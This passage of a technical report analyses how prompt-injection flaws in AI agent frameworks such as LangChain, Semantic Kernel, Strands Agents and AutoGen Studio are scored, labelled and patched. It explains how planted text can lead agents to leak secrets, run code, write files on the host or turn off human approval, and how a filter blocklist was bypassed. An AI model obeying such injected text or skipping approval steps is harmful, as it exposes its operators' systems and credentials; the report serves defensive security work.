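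Requiring a CVE for every paid report would probably backfire, because vendors could avoid the requirement by paying for fewer reports or by closing more of them as "informative", as GitHub first did with Guan's. Before closing a ticket, a bounty program could instead apply the CVE Program's existing, narrower test of whether people other than the supplier have to act or assess their risk. Under that test, the reports to Anthropic and Google would have required an advisory, but GitHub could reasonably have argued that the Copilot report did not.

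## Severity scores and labels: one LangChain flaw and 295 advisories

Bounties can be a poor guide to severity. LangChain paid $4,000 for the report of CVE-2025-68664, while Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it scored at 9.4. CVSS scores can also vary, even though they come from a published formula. GitHub scored the LangChain flaw 9.3, which counts as critical, and NIST scored it 8.2, which counts as high, although they disagreed on only one of the eight ratings that go into the formula.

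### Data that looked like a saved object

Serialization turns a program's objects into text that it can store or send, and deserialization turns the text back into objects. The langchain-core package marks its own serialized objects with a reserved key. According to GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), ordinary data could contain the same key, and the functions that saved such data did not escape it (mark it as plain data). When LangChain loaded the data, it therefore treated that part as one of its own objects.

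An attacker who controlled the data could use this to obtain secrets, such as the key for a paid model, from the application's environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program). Obtaining secrets this way depended on a LangChain setting that was on by default. The attacker could also create objects from a pre-approved set of classes, and creating some of these objects contacts the network or opens files.

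A model's reply includes metadata as well as text, and injected instructions can influence some of the metadata fields. LangChain saved and reloaded those fields while streaming results, so prompt injection could supply the data for the attack without the developer loading an untrusted file. LangChain called this the most common route and listed 12 ways an application could be exposed, including stored message history, some caches and an older version of its event streaming.

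Yarden Porat, who also found the CrewAI flaws, reported the problem on December 4, 2025. LangChain's maintainers acknowledged it the next day and published an advisory on December 23. According to Cyata, the flaw had gone unnoticed for two and a half years. Porat had been studying the code that loads objects, but the fault was a missing step in the code that saves them.

The patch added the missing step and restricted loading. LangChain now loads only classes on an allowlist, reads secrets from the environment only if the developer enables this, and blocks Jinja2 templates by default. The maintainers warned that these changes could break some applications. This score is for a flaw that LangChain accepted and fixed in its own code, unlike the disputed 9.8 for CVE-2025-46059.

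### Working out 9.3 and 8.2

A CVSS vector lists the ratings behind a score in shorthand. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-68664* (2025) reproduces the vectors from GitHub and NIST, which differ only in the Scope rating (S). GitHub chose "changed" (S:C) and NIST chose "unchanged" (S:U). They agreed on the other seven ratings, and CVSS 3.1 assigns a number to each of those.

| Metric | Rating for CVE-2025-68664 | Number |
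|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
| Confidentiality impact (C) | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity impact (I) | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability impact (A) | None | 0 |

The first four numbers give the exploitability part of the score, which is the same for both organizations:

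8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The last three combine into one measure of damage:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

If Scope is unchanged, the formula multiplies the damage by 6.42, adds exploitability, and rounds up to the next tenth:

6.42 × 0.6568 = 4.217
4.217 + 3.887 = 8.104, which rounds up to 8.2

If Scope is changed, the formula uses a different expression for the damage and multiplies the total by 1.08:

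7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717
1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3

The Scope rating therefore accounts for the whole difference. Before rounding, the larger damage figure adds 0.5 points and the multiplier adds about 0.7. Together they move the flaw from high to critical, which matters to any company that sets patching deadlines by those categories.

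### Scope in a library without its own boundary

Scope records whether a flaw in one component harms something outside the control of that component's security authority, meaning whatever decides who may access what. Scope changes if code escapes from a virtual machine and damages the host computer, which is supposed to be separate, but not if a flaw corrupts only the vulnerable program's own records.

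This is hard to judge for a framework because it has no such authority of its own. langchain-core runs inside the developer's application and shares its memory, permissions and environment variables. NIST's rating is defensible because the flawed code and the stolen secrets sit in the same process, so the attack crosses no boundary. But the secrets are usually keys to something else, such as a database or an account with a model provider, which is an argument for GitHub's rating.

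Neither organization explains its choice in the record. NIST's choice seems slightly closer to the definition, because the attacker must take another step to harm the other system. GitHub's may be more useful to someone who has to replace every key the application could read.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* has the same vector as GitHub's but describes the flaw as allowing arbitrary code execution. That description is hard to reconcile with the vector, since an attacker who can run any code can usually alter or delete data too. Rating integrity and availability as high would give a score of 9.8 with Scope unchanged and 10.0 with it changed. Cyata found a path to code execution only if the application later rendered a malicious template, and CISA separately judged the technical impact to be "partial". The lower impact ratings therefore look better supported than Red Hat's description.

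The change history in NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* shows that NIST added its score on January 13, 2026, three weeks after publication. Such disagreements will appear less often in the NVD now that NIST no longer routinely gives second scores.

CVSS 4.0 replaces the Scope metric with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to "subsequent" systems, which more clearly describes an attack that passes through an agent. CVSS 3.1 and 4.0 can also give the same flaw very different scores. Context7, a service that supplies software documentation to coding agents, had a flaw that let planted instructions make an agent steal credentials and delete files on a developer's machine. VulnCheck scored it 9.0 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.4 under CVSS 4.0, according to GCVE.

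VulnCheck had attributed all the harm to systems outside Context7. Under the older formula, this change of scope raised the score. The newer formula gave harm to other systems less weight than the same harm to Context7, a distinction that would presumably not matter to the developer who lost the files.

### When a model stands between attacker and sink

CVSS 3.1 rates attack complexity as low if an attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly, and as high if success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. An injection that works only occasionally fits neither rating well, because any one attempt will probably fail but the attacker can easily try again. The metric doesn't include a success rate.

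GitHub and NIST both rated the LangChain flaw's attack complexity as low. This is defensible if the rating covers only the framework, because LangChain mishandled the data every time it arrived. Some of the 12 routes also involved no model, and scorers are supposed to rate a library by its worst reasonable use. But the rating doesn't measure how often injected text would produce the metadata needed to trigger the flaw. That rate could change whenever a developer switched models, even if LangChain's code and score stayed the same.

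User interaction is similarly hard to score. The CVSS metric records whether an attack requires someone other than the attacker to do something, such as open an attachment. An agent may open the attachment itself because its user told it earlier to sort the mail. Scorers have to decide whether that request counts as user interaction.

These choices greatly affect the score. The table applies the CVSS 3.1 formula to CVE-2025-68664 with its other ratings unchanged.

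| Attack complexity | User interaction | Score, Scope unchanged | Score, Scope changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Low | Required | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| High | None | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| High | Required | 5.9 | 6.9 |

The lower rows would be odd choices for LangChain's worst case, but they could describe an application in which prompt injection is the attacker's only route and a person has to start each task. The flaw could therefore be rated anywhere from medium to critical even if everyone agreed about the damage.

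Amazon's scores for two flaws in its own software show the problem. Strands Agents is Amazon's open-source kit for building agents, and a companion package supplies ready-made tools. One runs operating system commands and another runs Python code, and both are supposed to ask a person for approval first.

AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) explains that the command tool let the model fill in the parameter that turned approval off. Text planted in a document could then lead the model to skip the approval step. Three weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) described a similar bypass in the Python tool, through a third tool that calls several others at once. Version 0.8.5 fixed it by reading the approval setting only from an environment variable, which the operator controls and the model can't supply as a parameter.

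The scores and ratings in the table come from the CVE records that GCVE reproduces.

| | CVE-2026-18733, command tool | CVE-2026-78379, Python tool |
|---|---|---|
| Published | August 3, 2026 | August 25, 2026 |
| Attack complexity, CVSS 3.1 | Low | High |
| User interaction, CVSS 3.1 | Required | None |
| Score, CVSS 3.1 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Attack complexity, CVSS 4.0 | Low | Low |
| User interaction, CVSS 4.0 | Active | None |
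| Score, CVSS 4.0 | 7.5 | 9.2 |

The command flaw scores higher under the older version of the scoring system, but the Python flaw scores much higher under the newer one. Amazon rated the damage as high in every category for both flaws, so the reversal comes entirely from how Amazon described the route of attack.

The Python flaw may have been rated high complexity because the bypass worked only if an agent had two particular tools. CVSS 4.0 has a separate metric for such conditions, called attack requirements, but Amazon marked them as present for both flaws. The user interaction ratings are harder to explain. One attack is rated as needing a person's active participation and the other as needing none, yet both require somebody to be running an agent that reads hostile text, and in both the bypass means that nobody is asked for approval.

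Users may not notice the discrepancy. On the day of publication, NVD's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) showed only the 9.2 score, with no assessment from NIST. A security team that still sorts by CVSS 3.1 would have filed the flaw as high instead of critical.

Other cases are easier to rate. nnU-Net, a project for dividing images into labelled regions, used Anthropic's Claude Code action to sort incoming issues. The workflow ran whenever anyone opened an issue, so GitHub could reasonably rate CVE-2026-44246 as needing no user interaction. CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack.

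### The same injection with different tools

Impact is the hardest part to rate for a framework, because it depends on what the developer has connected to the model. In its catalogue entry, MITRE calls the consequences of prompt injection "entirely contextual". The result might be an offensive reply, or code execution if the model's output goes to an interpreter.

The code editors Windsurf and Eclipse Theia both put file names into the prompt, so a specially named file could carry instructions to the model. The two flaws have the same CVSS 4.0 values for how an attacker reaches the software, how difficult the attack is and what the user has to do. Tenable, a security company and CNA, rated the damage from the Windsurf flaw as low and scored the flaw 4.6. The Eclipse Foundation rated the damage from the Theia flaw as high and scored the flaw 8.4, because other features of the editor could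 turn an injection into data theft or command execution.

Both scores may be right, since each describes a finished product with known features. The maintainers of LangChain or Strands don't know what features the applications built on their frameworks will have. They can score the worst reasonable application, which will alarm people whose agents have only a search tool, or a typical one, which will understate the danger to people whose agents can run commands.

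Even for finished products, scorers differ on how much an injection matters. INCIBE scored a flaw in the customer-service chatbot Millie at 8.7 because a user could bypass its restrictions, obtain prohibited information and use the company's model account for other tasks. GitLab gave 4.3 to a flaw in its AI code review that could expose information from projects the user wasn't authorized to see. The two scores come from different CVSS versions, and the GitLab attack required an account. Still, most companies would probably worry more about the GitLab flaw than its lower score suggests.

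### Proposals for a different score

Researchers were questioning whether CVSS suited language models before most of these flaws had a record. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, collected 56 attacks on language models, eight in each of seven groups, and scored them with CVSS and three other systems. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI each generated ratings, and the researchers checked the reasoning and averaged the results.

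The scores varied little from one attack to another. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the rating factors, especially those limited to fixed values, as in CVSS, could not be used to distinguish such attacks. They called for more flexible measures designed for language models.

Their method may have produced some of that uniformity, because averaging three models' ratings tends to remove extremes. They also tested the models on nine older vulnerabilities that human analysts had already scored, and the CVSS ratings matched exactly for seven. But those records had been public for years, so the scores may have been in the models' training data. Most of the 56 attacks also targeted the model itself, whereas flaws like LangChain's are in the code around it.

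Published records labeled as prompt injection have CVSS 3.1 scores ranging from 4.3 to 9.8. Different attacks can get different scores, but two similar flaws may also get very different scores for reasons the scorer doesn't state.

OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which adjusts a CVSS score for traits of the agent, such as how independently it acts and which tools it can use. This addresses a real omission in CVSS. It would work best for a company assessing an agent it runs, because the company knows that agent's traits. The maintainers of a library would have to guess them, and a more detailed formula could make the guess look more exact than it is. The traits also overlap with existing CVSS ratings, so a scorer who has already rated the damage as high because an agent can run commands might count the same tool twice. Neither the LangChain record nor the two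 Strands records include an AIVSS score.

### CWE-1427 and its 19 records

Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the CWE entry for prompt injection in June 2024, and MITRE added it to the catalogue that November as CWE-1427. The entry applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions.

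MITRE describes "prompt injection" as a name for the attack, whichever weakness allows it, and CWE-1427 as only one such weakness. MITRE tells people who assign CWE-1427 to make sure the fault lies in how the product builds its prompts. A different label may be needed if the product drew on third-party content it should never have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. So CWE-1427 may be the wrong label for an attack through a malicious email or web page, even though it is the entry most people would look up.

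The file-name flaws in Windsurf and Theia fit the definition well. CVE-2026-78379 fits it poorly, even though Amazon gave it this label and used the entry's wording in its description. The fault was that model output could turn off a person's right to approve code. Amazon's fix removed the model's control over a security setting, but did not change how Strands builds prompts or help the model recognize hostile text.

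Amazon used another label for a closely related flaw in the same package. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) concerns a web request tool that could attach a stored credential for approved sites. The model could set a parameter it should not have controlled, so an attacker who influenced the model could obtain the credential. OSV's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) lists this as incorrect authorization (CWE-863), which describes the defect better than CWE-1427 does, but a search for CWE-1427 will miss it.

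MITRE also lists CWE-1426, which covers products that don't properly check a generative model's output, with CWE-1427 among the weaknesses specific to AI. Many of the framework flaws that reach a sink through a tool call seem to belong under CWE-1426.

A record can carry more than one label, which would solve much of this. GitHub labelled a flaw in a small calculation server as both code injection (CWE-94) and CWE-1427. The server ran mathematical expressions as code without checking them properly, and a model could pass it a malicious one. Developers can see from the first label what to repair, while security teams can see from the second that hostile text could reach the code through a model. The Eclipse Foundation also used two labels for each of its Theia flaws.

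Few CNAs use CWE-1427. GCVE lists 19 CVE records with it, the newest from October 15, 2026. Twelve have appeared since May, so use is growing. But GCVE's list would include only about one in 7,000 of the CVE records that Lbath and colleagues counted for the first ten months of 2026. CVE-2025-68664 is not on the list because GitHub labelled it as deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502). The disputed CVE-2025-46059 is also missing because CISA labelled it as code injection.

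The project that receives the CVE also varies. nnU-Net's maintainers got one for the way they had set up Anthropic's action, and they fixed their own workflow. This is consistent with the CVE Program's rule that a product that uses another product unsafely gets its own CVE number. Other projects with the same setup could therefore each need a record, and most will never file one.

MITRE's advice on repairs is uneven. One example recommends accepting only input in the expected format, which a developer can test without a model. Another says that telling the model not to reveal a secret "significantly" mitigates the risk, but this works only if the model obeys. Google made a similar change after Guan's report, with the same weakness. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt, which is the better fix. It recommends running each test several times and repeating the tests whenever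 the model changes.

### What 295 advisories contain

If labels rarely mention a model, researchers have to read the advisories to count prompt injection flaws. Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm" and "embeddings" and for the names of model companies and frameworks. They found 295 advisories covering 133 software packages.

A keyword can appear in an advisory for software that has little to do with language models, so the researchers read the documentation for each package. They judged that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, existed mainly to run or manage language models. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, were general tools that often support such systems, such as databases used for search. The remaining 35 advisories concerned unrelated software.

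The researchers then drew 100 advisories at random from the first two groups. Two of the researchers independently assigned each advisory one or more of OWASP's ten risk categories for language model applications. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95. AC1 is less affected by categories that rarely apply, which probably explains the gap. The researchers settled their differences by discussion.

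| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |

The figures add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories carried several labels. Of the 18 advisories that involved prompt injection, ten also involved improper output handling, ten involved excessive agency, and seven involved both. So in 13 of the 18, the researchers also found fault with how the software used the model's output or how much power it gave the model. This supports the view that framework maintainers can often do something about prompt injection, though the cases are few and had all already qualified for an advisory.

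The most common category, supply chain risk, is less informative because OWASP's definition includes compromised tools and dependencies, and nearly every package in the sample is a dependency of some application. The advisories in this category had widely varying CWE labels, from missing authentication to SQL injection.

Across all 295 advisories, the most frequent CWE label was code injection, with 24 uses, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. CWE-1427 was not among the ten most common. Shifat and colleagues report finding no new type of coding weakness specific to language models. They are probably right that most of these defects would be familiar to any security engineer. But the people who wrote the advisories chose the labels, and a count of labels can't easily reveal a new kind of weakness if those people keep using the old ones. They seldom used CWE-1427.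 GCVE lists at most six records with that label from before the end of the study period.

About 65% of the entries were high or critical in severity, and about one in five had no fix when Shifat and colleagues collected the data. GitHub records severity and fix status in machine-readable fields, along with the package and its affected versions. No field records whether a language model was involved or whether an attacker could reach the flaw through one, so the researchers had to work that out by hand.

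The same gap affects anyone who runs agents. A company can use its scanner to list every critical flaw in its Python packages, but not every flaw that an email to its agent could trigger. LangChain clearly explained the role of prompt injection in the text of its advisory for CVE-2025-68664, but the flaw's label and score would be the same if no model had been involved. A yes-or-no field for prompt injection would help, although maintainers would need guidance on what counts, since almost any tool in an agent framework can receive text from a model.

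The study's counts don't measure how common prompt injection is. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword search can miss relevant advisories, that assigning OWASP categories takes judgment, and that they left out flaws disclosed elsewhere. A flaw like the one Guan reported to Anthropic could not appear in the data because nobody published an advisory for it. Reports that LangChain or OpenClaw rejected as prompt injection alone would be missing for the same reason. The 18 cases therefore show which kind of prompt injection gets through the reporting process, and they probably overrepresent injections that involved an identifiable fault in code.

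## Semantic Kernel: two flaws and two kinds of patch

Semantic Kernel, the Microsoft framework behind the hotel-finder agent, has versions for Python and .NET, Microsoft's software platform. Microsoft's security researchers found two flaws in it that could turn prompt injection into code execution on the machine running the agent, and reported both to the company's Security Response Center. In CVE-2026-26030, a search filter ran a value the model chose as code. In CVE-2026-25592, the framework mistakenly made a file-transfer function available to the model. The maintainers fixed the first flaw by restricting what the filter accepts, and the second mainly by removing the model's access to the function.

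### A search value that ran as code

To find hotels in Paris, Semantic Kernel filtered records with a lambda expression, a one-line Python function that checked whether a record's city equaled "Paris". It wrote the function as text, put the city name supplied by the model between quotation marks, and had Python run the result. Microsoft found that Semantic Kernel didn't sanitize the name first, so a value that closed the quotation marks early could run as code, the same class of mistake as SQL injection.

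The flaw affected agents whose search tool used the in-memory vector store with its default filter. The attacker also needed a way to influence what the agent read. In Microsoft's demonstration, a single prompt opened the calculator on the agent's machine, which is a common, harmless way to show that an attacker could have run malicious code.

The design seems to date from June 2025, when Microsoft (2025) overhauled this part of the Python package and added the function that builds the filter. According to the checklist for that change, all unit tests passed and the contributor added new ones "where possible". Microsoft (2025) promoted the new lambda filters as type-safe and expressive. They replaced filter objects that took the field name and the value as separate arguments. The old objects were clumsier to use, but a value is easier to keep from running as code if it never becomes part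 of a line of code.

To stop attackers from running code through the filter, Semantic Kernel accepted only lambda expressions, rejected any that contained a blocklisted name, and ran the rest without Python's built-in functions. The researchers got past all three safeguards with a valid lambda that used several names missing from the blocklist and reached dangerous functions without the built-in ones. They also noticed that the blocklist ignored one form of syntax, although their attack didn't rely on it.

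### Four restrictions on the filter

According to Microsoft, four layers protect Python users from version 1.39.4 onward. Semantic Kernel first parses the filter into a syntax tree, made up of parts such as comparisons, names and function calls, and then checks those parts.

| What Semantic Kernel checks | What it accepts | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Listed constructs, such as comparisons, and/or logic, arithmetic and fixed values | Allowlist |
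| Function calls | Calls to functions listed as safe | Allowlist |
| Names | Only the name that stands for the record being searched | Allowlist with one entry |
| Attributes | Anything except listed attributes that lead into Python's internals | Blocklist |

An attribute is a property of an object, such as a record's city. A filter has to read attributes, so the maintainers couldn't forbid them all. They blocked a list of dangerous ones, though they could perhaps have allowed only the fields a developer had declared for the records. This layer is the most like the old blocklist and the most likely to need additions. The other three layers limit what an attacker could do with a dangerous attribute that isn't on the list.

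The maintainers may have needed two attempts. According to a copy of the release notes for version 1.39.2 at NewReleases, a developer "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores, which probably means that an allowlist replaced the blocklist. The change that the official advisory links to came two versions later. GitHub's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) describes that change only as blocking dangerous attribute names, as does Miggo, a security company that analyzed the code. If this reading is right, the allowlist came first and left a gap, because a filter made entirely of permitted syntax could still read a dangerous attribute. Microsoft's post, however, presents all four layers as one fix.

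A later version of Microsoft's code changes how the model's value gets into the filter, which none of the four layers does. It writes the value as a Python literal and escapes any quotation marks inside it, so Python reads the whole value as data. This corrects the original mistake, though it is unclear which release first included the change.

The layers are still necessary because an attacker may not need to go through the model. In its entry for the flaw, Microsoft (2026) describes applications that let users submit whole filter expressions over a network. Quoting can't protect these applications, since the expression is supposed to be code.

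### A file-transfer function offered by mistake

The SessionsPythonPlugin lets an agent run Python code in an isolated container in Microsoft's cloud. Code in the container should not be able to access the host, the computer that runs the agent. But developers need to move files between the two, so the plugin has upload and download functions that run on the host.

In the .NET version, the download function had a marker that made Semantic Kernel offer it to the model as a tool. Microsoft says this was accidental. The model could choose where on the host to save a file, and the function did not check the location. An attacker who influenced the model could therefore use the function to get a malicious program out of the container and into a place where the host would later run it, without breaking the container's isolation.

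The upload function had the reverse problem, in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the host, so injected instructions could copy private files such as login keys into the container.

The maintainers removed the marker from the download function, so it is no longer exposed to the model. Developers can still call it from their own code, so the .NET fix, version 1.71.0, also adds a check that resolves the full path and then confirms that it is inside a permitted directory. The path is resolved first because the same location can be written in many ways, and a check on the raw text could miss some of them.

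The default for uploads is less clear. Microsoft mentions "opt-in protections", which could mean that the checks are off until a developer turns them on. Miggo reports that uploads themselves are off until a developer enables a setting with "dangerous" in its name and lists the allowed directories. Miggo's account is more specific and probably right, but anyone who relies on uploads has reason to check the settings after upgrading.

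GitHub's *Semantic Kernel has Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) also offers a workaround for people who can't upgrade. They can write a function invocation filter that checks file paths against an allowlist. Microsoft's *What are Filters?* describes this kind of filter as code that runs every time the agent calls a function. The function invocation filter is unrelated to the search filter in CVE-2026-26030.

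### When the attack text changes

Removing the download function from the model's tools works however the injection is worded and wherever it is hidden, because the model can no longer call that function. The protection would hold even if the attacker controlled the model's output completely.

The search filter still accepts values from the model, and Semantic Kernel has to handle each of them safely. But its allowlists handle new wording far better than the old blocklist did. An attacker could get past the blocklist by avoiding every name on it, but now has to build something harmful entirely from comparisons, arithmetic and other permitted parts. The quoting in the later code is even stronger against injection through a model's value, because it doesn't depend on detecting whether the value is dangerous.

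The maintainers could not have fixed the filter flaw by removing search, because an agent that finds hotels has to search. Removing the download function was an easier choice because nobody had meant to give it to the model. When maintainers remove a tool they included on purpose, users lose functionality. For example, CrewAI deleted its Code Interpreter and left users to find their own sandbox.

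Removing a function also protects only against misuse of that function. An agent with another tool that writes files could still do similar damage, and any uploads a developer has enabled depend on path checks. Those checks are easier to get right than a filter on code, because a developer can define exactly which paths are inside a directory but can't define as exactly which Python code is harmless.

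PT Security's *Bypassing the CVE-2026-25592 Patch in Microsoft Semantic Kernel* summarizes research claiming that the file-transfer patch can be bypassed. However, the .NET versions it names, 1.47.0 to 1.48.0, are older than the fix, so it is weak evidence that the bypass works on 1.71.0.

### What a regression test could check

Microsoft's post and the GitHub advisories don't describe the tests that accompany the patches, and Miggo's analyses cover only the code changes. It is therefore unclear from these sources whether the maintainers replay particular inputs or check a general rule, but the patches determine which general rules a test could check.

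The fix for the download function is the simplest to test. A developer can list the tools Semantic Kernel offers the model and confirm that the function isn't among them. The test needs no attack text or model, and it would fail if somebody repeated the original mistake by putting the marker back.

A test of the filter's syntax can go through every construct that Python's parser recognizes and confirm that Semantic Kernel rejects any that are not on the allowlist. The test can also cover constructs added in new versions of Python. A general test of the quoting can generate many arbitrary values and check that each one comes out of the filter unchanged, as text.

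The attribute blocklist is harder to test this way. A test can confirm that Semantic Kernel rejects every attribute on the list, but not that the list is complete. The path checks fall somewhere in between. Their rule is general, but the developer has to think of the different ways to make a path outside the directory look as if it were inside.

A much weaker patch for CVE-2026-26030 would have passed a regression test that tried only the researchers' payload. Adding the missing names to the old blocklist would have stopped their attack, but the code would still not have checked the form of syntax that the blocklist ignored.

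### Public in February, explained in May

The public records of these flaws are about three months older than the May 2026 disclosure date that some reports give. PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)*, for example, uses May 7, the date of Microsoft's research post. The timeline below draws on the two GitHub advisories, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026) and OSV's *Semantic Kernel has Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026). The release date of Python version 1.39.4 is less certain because it comes from Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030*, an AI-generated summary.

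| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 6 | GitHub publishes GHSA-2ww3-72rp-wpp4, and CVE-2026-25592 appears in the NVD |
| February 9 | GitHub reserves CVE-2026-26030 |
| February 10 | The maintainers release Python version 1.39.4 |
| February 19 | GitHub publishes CVE-2026-26030 and GHSA-xjw9-4gw8-4rqx |
| March 10 | Microsoft publishes its own entry for CVE-2026-26030 |
| May 7 | Microsoft's researchers explain both flaws |
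| June 29 | The Python community's advisory database adds CVE-2026-25592 |

Users therefore had 90 days to deal with the file-transfer flaw, and 77 days to deal with the filter flaw, before Microsoft explained how the attacks worked. Langflow's users had a detailed advisory but no official fixed release. Microsoft's delay probably helped people who upgraded promptly, but details of the filter flaw became public before May. Wiz lists a public demonstration of it and a technical article from March.

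The early warnings left out the risk from prompt injection. In its February advisory on the filter, GitHub named the component and the fixed version and advised against using the in-memory store in production, but did not mention models or prompt injection. In March, Microsoft explained the attack in terms of users who submit filter expressions. A developer whose application accepted no such expressions could reasonably have decided that the flaw didn't matter, and would have learned only in May that a hostile web page might be enough to exploit it.

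Python users could easily have missed the file-transfer flaw as well. The text of the GitHub advisory discusses only .NET, although its machine-readable data also lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected. The Python record came 143 days after the original, and its title still refers to the .NET version. In its May post, Microsoft says that users of older .NET versions are affected but doesn't give a Python version for this flaw. Anyone who installed Python version 1.39.4 because of the filter flaw got both fixes.

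### Two scores of 9.9

GitHub gave both flaws the same CVSS 3.1 ratings, for a critical score of 9.9. The attacker needs an account but no help from a victim, and can seriously damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. NVD shows no score of its own for the file-transfer flaw.

The score for the filter flaw varies slightly by source. The CVE record at MITRE lists 10, even though GitHub supplied that record too. The difference may come from whether the attacker needs an account, since the formula gives 10.0 if no account is needed and the other ratings stay the same. Microsoft's entry is inconsistent about this. It rates the flaw as requiring low privileges and open to "any authenticated attacker", but then describes an attack "without needing to sign in".

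Both scores also depend on rating Scope as changed. That rating is easy to defend for the file-transfer flaw because the attack crosses from an isolated container to the host. For the filter flaw, the attacker's code runs with the application's own permissions, so the rating is as debatable as it was for LangChain. With Scope unchanged, the filter flaw would score 8.8, which is high instead of critical.

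In its entry, Microsoft rates the filter flaw "Important", one step below critical on its own scale, and considers exploitation unlikely. The entry also gives a CVSS temporal score, which adjusts for circumstances that change, of 8.6, based on the existence of a fix and the lack of known exploit code. The latter no longer applied by May, because Microsoft's researchers had released the vulnerable hotel finder as a training exercise and invited readers to attack it.

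Some of the CWE labels seem mismatched. Microsoft labelled the filter flaw as an exposed dangerous function (CWE-749), which describes the file-transfer flaw well. GitHub labelled the filter flaw as code injection (CWE-94), which is the natural choice. It labelled the file-transfer flaw as path traversal (CWE-22), which covers the missing location check but not the decision to offer the function to the model. Neither flaw has the prompt injection label, CWE-1427.

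### Looking for past attacks

Upgrading stops future attacks but does not reveal earlier ones. The February advisories and Microsoft's March entry don't cover this, but the May post does for the filter flaw. In it, Microsoft told users to search the period between first deploying a vulnerable version and installing 1.39.4 for unexpected programs started by the agent, unusual outgoing connections, and changes that would let an attacker return. Anyone who found such signs was to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential the agent could reach, and investigate which other systems were exposed.

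This is good advice, and few of the other vendors in these cases offered anything like it. But it came 77 days after the CVE record, and Microsoft's search queries cover only the previous 30 days. Someone who upgraded in February and ran them unchanged in May would have searched only a period when the agent was already safe. To search the period before the upgrade, users would have had to extend the dates and have logs from that far back. The queries also match on the framework's name in the program's path or command, so they could miss an agent that a developer had named something else.

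The file-transfer flaw got no equivalent instructions, only general advice to watch for agents that start command lines or put files in the Windows Startup folder. Microsoft recorded no exploitation of the filter flaw as of March, and Wiz found no confirmed cases later. Attacks may still have gone unnoticed, because an attack through an agent can look like ordinary use of its tools, and most users had no reason to look for one before May.

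### AutoJack, a flaw that never reached a release

In June 2026, Microsoft's researchers described a flaw they called AutoJack in another of the company's projects, AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for building groups of agents. According to Microsoft, AutoGen Studio could start local tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The component that started them trusted any connection from the same computer, required no login, and ran whatever command the connection supplied.

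Developer tools often trust the local computer as a shortcut, which normally keeps out websites that a person visits. This fails if a browsing agent runs on the same machine, because a script on a page the agent opens can appear to come from that machine. AutoJack works even against a model that resists every prompt injection, because the attacker only needs the agent to open a hostile page, as it would if a user innocently asked for a summary of it. Microsoft notes that its injection filter might stop planted text from sending an agent to the page, but would not stop the script.

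The fix is partly similar to the removal of Semantic Kernel's download function, because the incoming connection can no longer supply a command to AutoGen Studio. AutoGen Studio now stores the settings on the server beforehand, lets the connection refer to them only by an identifier, and refuses any identifier it doesn't recognize. A script with a different command would therefore fail in the same way as the original. The maintainers also ended the exemption from login checks.

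The maintainers made these changes before the vulnerable component appeared in any release on PyPI, the public repository where most people get Python packages. Microsoft checked this by downloading the current release and searching all 55 of its Python files. The flaw exposed only developers who built AutoGen Studio from the project's main branch on GitHub after the MCP feature was added and before the fix.

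AutoJack does not seem to have received a CVE. Microsoft labels AutoJack's three weaknesses with CWE numbers and identifies the fix by its commit, b047730. A CVE record would have been of limited use because scanners had no affected release to match. But developers who had built from the main branch still needed to act, which is the CVE Program's usual reason for a record. With no advisory to alert them, they had to come across Microsoft's post or happen to update their copy.

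## Repeated patches in LangChain and Flowise

Semantic Kernel's maintainers may have needed two attempts to repair their search filter, although Microsoft presented the work as one fix. The evidence is clearer for LangChain and Flowise. Each project released a fix, and within five months of the first CVE record, a second was published for something the fix had missed. A test built from the first report would have caught the problems described in the later records.

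### A check that two template classes skipped

A prompt template is text with gaps that an application fills in before sending it to a model. The developer normally writes the template, and the user supplies only the values. One of LangChain's three template formats is based on Python's f-strings. Each gap in this format was supposed to hold a variable's name, but LangChain also accepted expressions that read a variable's properties or looked up items inside it, and Python evaluated them when it filled the gaps.

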